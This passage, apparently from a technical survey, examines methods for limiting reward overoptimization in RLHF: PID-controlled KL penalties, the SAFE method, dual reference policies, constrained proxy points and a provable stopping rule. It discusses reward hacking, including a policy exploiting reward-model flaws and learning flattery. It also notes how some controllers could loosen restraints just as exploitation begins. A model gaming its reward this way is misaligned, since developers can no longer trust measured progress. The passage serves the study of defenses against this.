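where P, I and D are constants. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain what the extra terms do. They study agents that maximize a reward while keeping some cost below a limit. The standard method adds each violation of the limit to a multiplier on the cost, which is integral control. The multiplier keeps growing until the cost is back at its limit, so the penalty is strongest just when the agent no longer needs it, and the cost then falls too far. Combining this update with gradient descent gives the equation of an oscillator. A proportional term adds damping to that equation. A derivative term reacts to where the cost is heading,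 though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

The earlier length example shows the effect when b = 2, k = 0.25, and the controller targets a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a length of 1. β starts at zero, and neither β nor the sum of errors can go negative. With I = 0.5 and no other terms, the KL divergence peaks at 1.52 nats, about three times the target. Adding P = 2 lowers the peak to 1.03 nats, and then adding D = 0.5 lowers it to 0.91. Doubling D to 1 makes the length swing back and forth.

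*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter agent that works with images and video, using a PID controller on β to hold the average KL divergence near 0.15 nats per token. In a later phase, the agent continues to learn, using majority votes among its own answers, while a KL penalty holds the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20. When Zhou removed the safety controls from this phase, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed.

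However, a per-token corridor still allows a large divergence over a whole response. At 0.15 nats per token, a 200-token response is 30 nats from the reference. In the later phase, the reference is also a moving average of the policy itself, so the corridor limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go.

### What staying on target guarantees

Suppose a controller holds the KL divergence in the length example at exactly half a nat. If the reward model scores long answers higher (b = 2), the policy settles at z = 1, the best length, and its true reward rises from −0.5 to 0. If the reward model scores short answers higher (b = −3), the policy settles at z = −1, and its true reward falls to −2. In both cases the KL divergence is on target, β is steady and the proxy reward has risen, so a developer could not tell from measurements inside the loop that the second run had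 failed.

The earlier bound for sub-Gaussian errors limits the rise in average error to σ at half a nat of KL divergence, and to 7.7σ at the 30 nats of the example above. A KL controller can enforce the limit on divergence, but σ has to come from labels, so the controller supplies only part of the guarantee.

Measured KL divergence can also be wrong. Training code usually estimates it by averaging log(π/π_ref) over sampled tokens. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes a run in which this estimate was slightly negative at step 1,400, although true KL divergence is never negative. An adaptive controller lowers the penalty when the estimate is negative. By step 1,550, the estimate had jumped to 2.89 nats per token and the reward had fallen from 0.71 to 0.41. Over the last 50 of those steps, a rule with Ziegler and colleagues' constants could have raised the penalty coefficient β by a factor of at most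 2.7.

### SAFE

Maity's method changes PPO in several ways. It replaces the usual critic, a network that predicts a response's reward, with two critics and combines their predictions using a soft minimum. It adds a penalty that applies only when the KL estimate exceeds a threshold and is stronger when the policy's entropy is low. A PID controller moves the threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 nats per token. Its error signal is the difference between the smoothed proxy reward's rate of improvement and a target of 0.001 per step. A multiplier also loosens the threshold early in training and while the reward is rising, and tightens it when the reward plateaus.

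Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 5,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Mean reward, last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Drops of more than 20 percent | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critics' loss | 28 | 435 |

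SAFE's run was steadier, but it ended at almost the same reward. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁷⁵, comes from comparing individual training steps, which are not independent samples, so it is weak evidence of how a second run would behave. Maity did not test the components separately and acknowledges that the method has more than eight settings to tune by hand.

All the rewards in the table are proxy rewards. Maity did not test SAFE against a reward model with known flaws and calls its resistance to reward hacking a hypothesis. He also writes that SAFE "cannot eliminate reward hacking without improving reward model fidelity".

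Two parts of that hypothesis look doubtful. The first is Maity's claim that pessimistic critics make overrated responses less attractive. Training rewards a response for its score minus the critics' prediction, so a lower prediction makes the response more attractive, and standardizing each batch removes any shift that all responses share. The second, more serious problem is that the threshold rule allows more divergence when the proxy reward is rising quickly. In the medical example, the proxy reward rises by 0.40 between β = 1 and β = 0.5, while the true reward collapses. If that rise exceeded the target rate, the controller would loosen the limit on divergence just as exploitation took hold.

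Other controllers also use the reward as their feedback signal. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adapts the KL coefficient to the sign of the training reward, because that reward's scale is unknown in advance. Such a rule can balance two terms in the objective, but it cannot detect whether the reward is right.

### Two reference policies

PPO already restrains a policy in two ways. The KL penalty keeps it near the initial policy π₀, and a limit on each update keeps it near the current policy π_t. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints increasingly conflict as π_t moves away from π₀, because the next policy must stay close to both. They replace them with one weighted penalty:

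β · [(1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π₀) + α · KL(π ‖ π_t)].

Here α is the weight on the current policy, as in Chen and colleagues' loop. (He and colleagues use α for the other weight.) They prove that this equals an ordinary KL penalty toward a single reference proportional to π₀^(1−α) · π_t^α. That reference moves partway with the policy as the policy improves.

One experiment compared standard PPO with two versions that use both penalties, one with PPO's limit on updates and one without. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers to 1,000 test prompts about helpfulness. The two versions with penalties beat the initial policy 88 and 90 percent of the time, against 81 percent for PPO, and won 59 and 60 percent of direct comparisons with PPO. They also reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence.

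That last improvement could not occur with exact optimization. If the reward model stays the same, a partly refreshed reference leads to the same policy as a fixed one with a KL weight of (1 − α)β, as in Chen and colleagues' loop. The double penalty therefore leads to the same set of policies by a different route, and the measured gain must come from using less unnecessary KL divergence along the way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO uses much more KL divergence than it needs.

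A more efficient optimizer does not protect against a bad reward model, although it makes better use of a good one. With β = 2 and α = 7/8, the medical example settles at the values in the bottom row of its first table, where the mean true reward is −0.71.

### Holding the proxy reward at its useful limit

Moskovitz and colleagues supply the missing connection by measuring it. They call the proxy reward at which the evaluation score peaks the proxy point, and they train the policy to reach that level and stay there. In their most successful version, the policy minimizes its KL divergence from the initial policy subject to

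mean proxy reward = proxy point.

A Lagrange multiplier on this constraint rises when the proxy reward is too low and falls when the reward is too high, going below zero if necessary. With several reward models, each has its own proxy point and multiplier, so their relative weights adjust during training.

Minimizing KL divergence matters because policies with the same proxy reward can have different true rewards. At β = 1 in the medical example, the mean proxy reward is 0.94 and the mean true reward is 0.41. A policy that gives C 47 percent of the time and A otherwise has the same proxy reward but a true reward of −0.47. Minimizing KL divergence excludes this policy because it is 1.08 nats from the reference instead of 0.20. For a single reward model, the policy with the least KL divergence at a given proxy reward is the exact solution for some β, so the method amounts to choosing β by looking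 at the true reward. The proxy point in the example is 0.76, which the policy reaches at β = 1.79, with a true reward of 0.44.

Moskovitz and colleagues ran their experiments with GPT-2 on short dialogues. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The "gold" score was an average of other automatic measures of overlap and diversity. They chose it because it made overoptimization appear, not because it matched human ratings. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the levels they found for each reward separately.

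The constrained method outperformed ordinary PPO, and its performance held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10 percent too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10 percent too high brought overoptimization back. The method therefore needs a fairly accurate estimate of the proxy point.

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, each with repeated gold evaluations. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run of twice the usual length. The search did well but sometimes stopped at a local maximum, and they caution that good thresholds were easy to find in this small problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model, repeating the unconstrained runs against a gold model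 and using the most conservative proxy point.

Human labels cost far more than automatic scores. If a later checkpoint would win 48 percent of comparisons with an earlier one, detecting that decline with 80 percent probability and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm takes about 4,900 human labels. Developers can space such checks widely, since the gold-standard reward in Gao and colleagues' curves falls little when the policy overshoots the peak by a factor of two in KL divergence.

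Over repeated rounds, developers have to find the proxy point again each time they retrain the reward model, because its new scale and new errors change how its scores relate to true reward. The labels also have to measure what people want. If labelers like flattery, the measured peak will come after the true one, and the controller will hold the policy at that later point.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

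The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists early-stopping indicators among the defenses against overoptimization. Most such indicators are empirical, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule with a proof. The rule needs no gold labels during training, though it assumes a limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

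They argue geometrically, describing a policy by its occupancy measure, which for a single prompt is the list of response probabilities. Mean reward is a linear function of this measure, so each reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction where mean reward rises fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because no probability can be negative.

Training that always takes the steepest path first moves in the direction of the proxy's arrow. If the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually some probability reaches zero, and the policy hits a face and must turn to follow it. Each turn increases the angle between the path and the proxy's arrow, and after one of these turns the true reward may begin to fall.

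Let φ be the angle between the current direction and the proxy's arrow, and suppose the true reward's arrow is at most θ from the proxy's. In the worst case, the true arrow lies on the far side, at φ + θ from the direction of travel. The true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's arrow).

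Developers can compute everything here except θ.

This example keeps the medical example's reference policy and proxy rewards, but C is now long and correct, with a true reward of 1, and B has a true reward of 1.5. The two arrows are 49 degrees apart. The steepest path first moves probability from A to C, which raises the true reward from 0.73 to 1.23. When A has no probability left, the path turns by 60 degrees and moves probability from B to C, which would lower the true reward to 1. With θ set to 50 degrees, the rule stops at the turn because 60 + 50 exceeds 90.

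If θ is a valid limit, no permitted step lowers the true reward, so the policy ends at least as good as it began. This is the kind of bound that the first section asked for, with ε = 0. Karwowski and colleagues also bound the regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. When both arrows have length 1 and are θ apart, the regret is at most

(greatest distance between two policies) − (distance moved) · cos θ.

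In the example, this allows a regret of up to 1.03, while the actual regret is 0.28. The reference policy's regret is only 0.78, so the guarantee against loss is more informative here.

They tested the rule in small artificial environments such as gridworlds, randomly generated decision problems and trees. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops when reward would start to fall under the worst reward function within the angle, even if reward under the actual function would have kept rising. In the example, if the proxy had been exactly right, stopping at the turn would have given up 31 percent of the possible gain.

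How well the stopping rule works depends on θ. In the original medical example, where C is wrong and worth −1, the arrows are 120 degrees apart. A developer who assumed 50 degrees would stop at the same turn as before, but with a mean true reward of −0.10, down from 0.40. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may do no better than unrestrained training if θ is invalid.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the same work, objects that real cases usually break this assumption. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer even roughly matched what the British wanted. The commenter calls such cases "failures of generalization, not approximation".

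For language models, the angle also has the problem that it gives every possible response equal weight, when nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish that no policy would write. Weighting responses by the reference policy's probabilities turns the angle's cosine into the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use. In the medical example, that correlation is 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees instead of 120. Developers can estimate the correlation from labels, but it describes the reference policy's responses and is much less informative about those that training makes common.

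Karwowski and colleagues sketch a multi-round version that uses the stopping rule to decide when to collect more feedback. Training begins with a rough proxy and a wide angle. Whenever the rule would stop training, the developer asks an oracle for a better proxy and a smaller valid angle, then continues from the current policy. They prove that the true reward never falls and that the process ends at the best policy, provided the oracle's angles shrink to zero.

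Iterative preference optimization provides only part of such an oracle, because new comparisons can produce a better reward model but not a valid bound on its remaining error. The angle also cannot shrink to zero if the labelers are biased. A developer who knew the size of that bias could stop at the corresponding angle and keep the guarantee against loss, but not the guarantee of reaching the best policy.
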